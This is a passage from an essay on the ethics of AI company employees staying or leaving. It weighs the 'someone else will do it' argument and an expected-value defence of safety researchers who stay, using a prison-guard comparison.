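In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building. They believe they may take part in an enormous wrong by continuing, but that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop. Benton left for METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, because he thinks the public won't demand restraint unless it can see what the companies are doing.

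Employees can also press for change without leaving. According to Deseret News (2026), 1,376 engineers and other experts at the leading companies signed an open letter in August asking for AI development to slow until people can be sure of controlling it. At least a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests many feared the consequences of speaking openly.

The fear of being replaced by someone worse matters a lot to a consequentialist, since an act that makes no difference does no harm. It matters less to a deontologist, for the same reason that applied to the camp guard. Häggström lists "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely motives of company leaders, but comments that explaining behaviour doesn't excuse it.

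A better case for staying at the company is that the work endangers the same people it protects. Suppose a safety researcher's presence helps the company move faster, adding one in a million to the risk of extinction, but their research lowers that risk by three in a million. On balance, everyone's risk falls by two in a million, which saves 16,400 lives in expectation. Nobody is sacrificed for anyone else's benefit, so staying is more like a doctor giving an unconscious patient a slightly risky drug that improves their chance of survival than like framing a colleague.

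Prisoners would also be better off with the less brutal guard, so benefiting the people you harm doesn't always justify harming them. But the guard beats people deliberately and is certain to hurt them, while the researcher imposes a small risk and is trying to reduce it. The defence also depends on the two estimates. If the research lowered the risk by only half of one in a million, the researcher would be making everyone less safe and would find that very hard to detect. A colleague whose job is to make the model more capable would find this defence even harder to use, because they would have to show that everyone is safer due to the company's lead over its rivals, rather than due to their own research.
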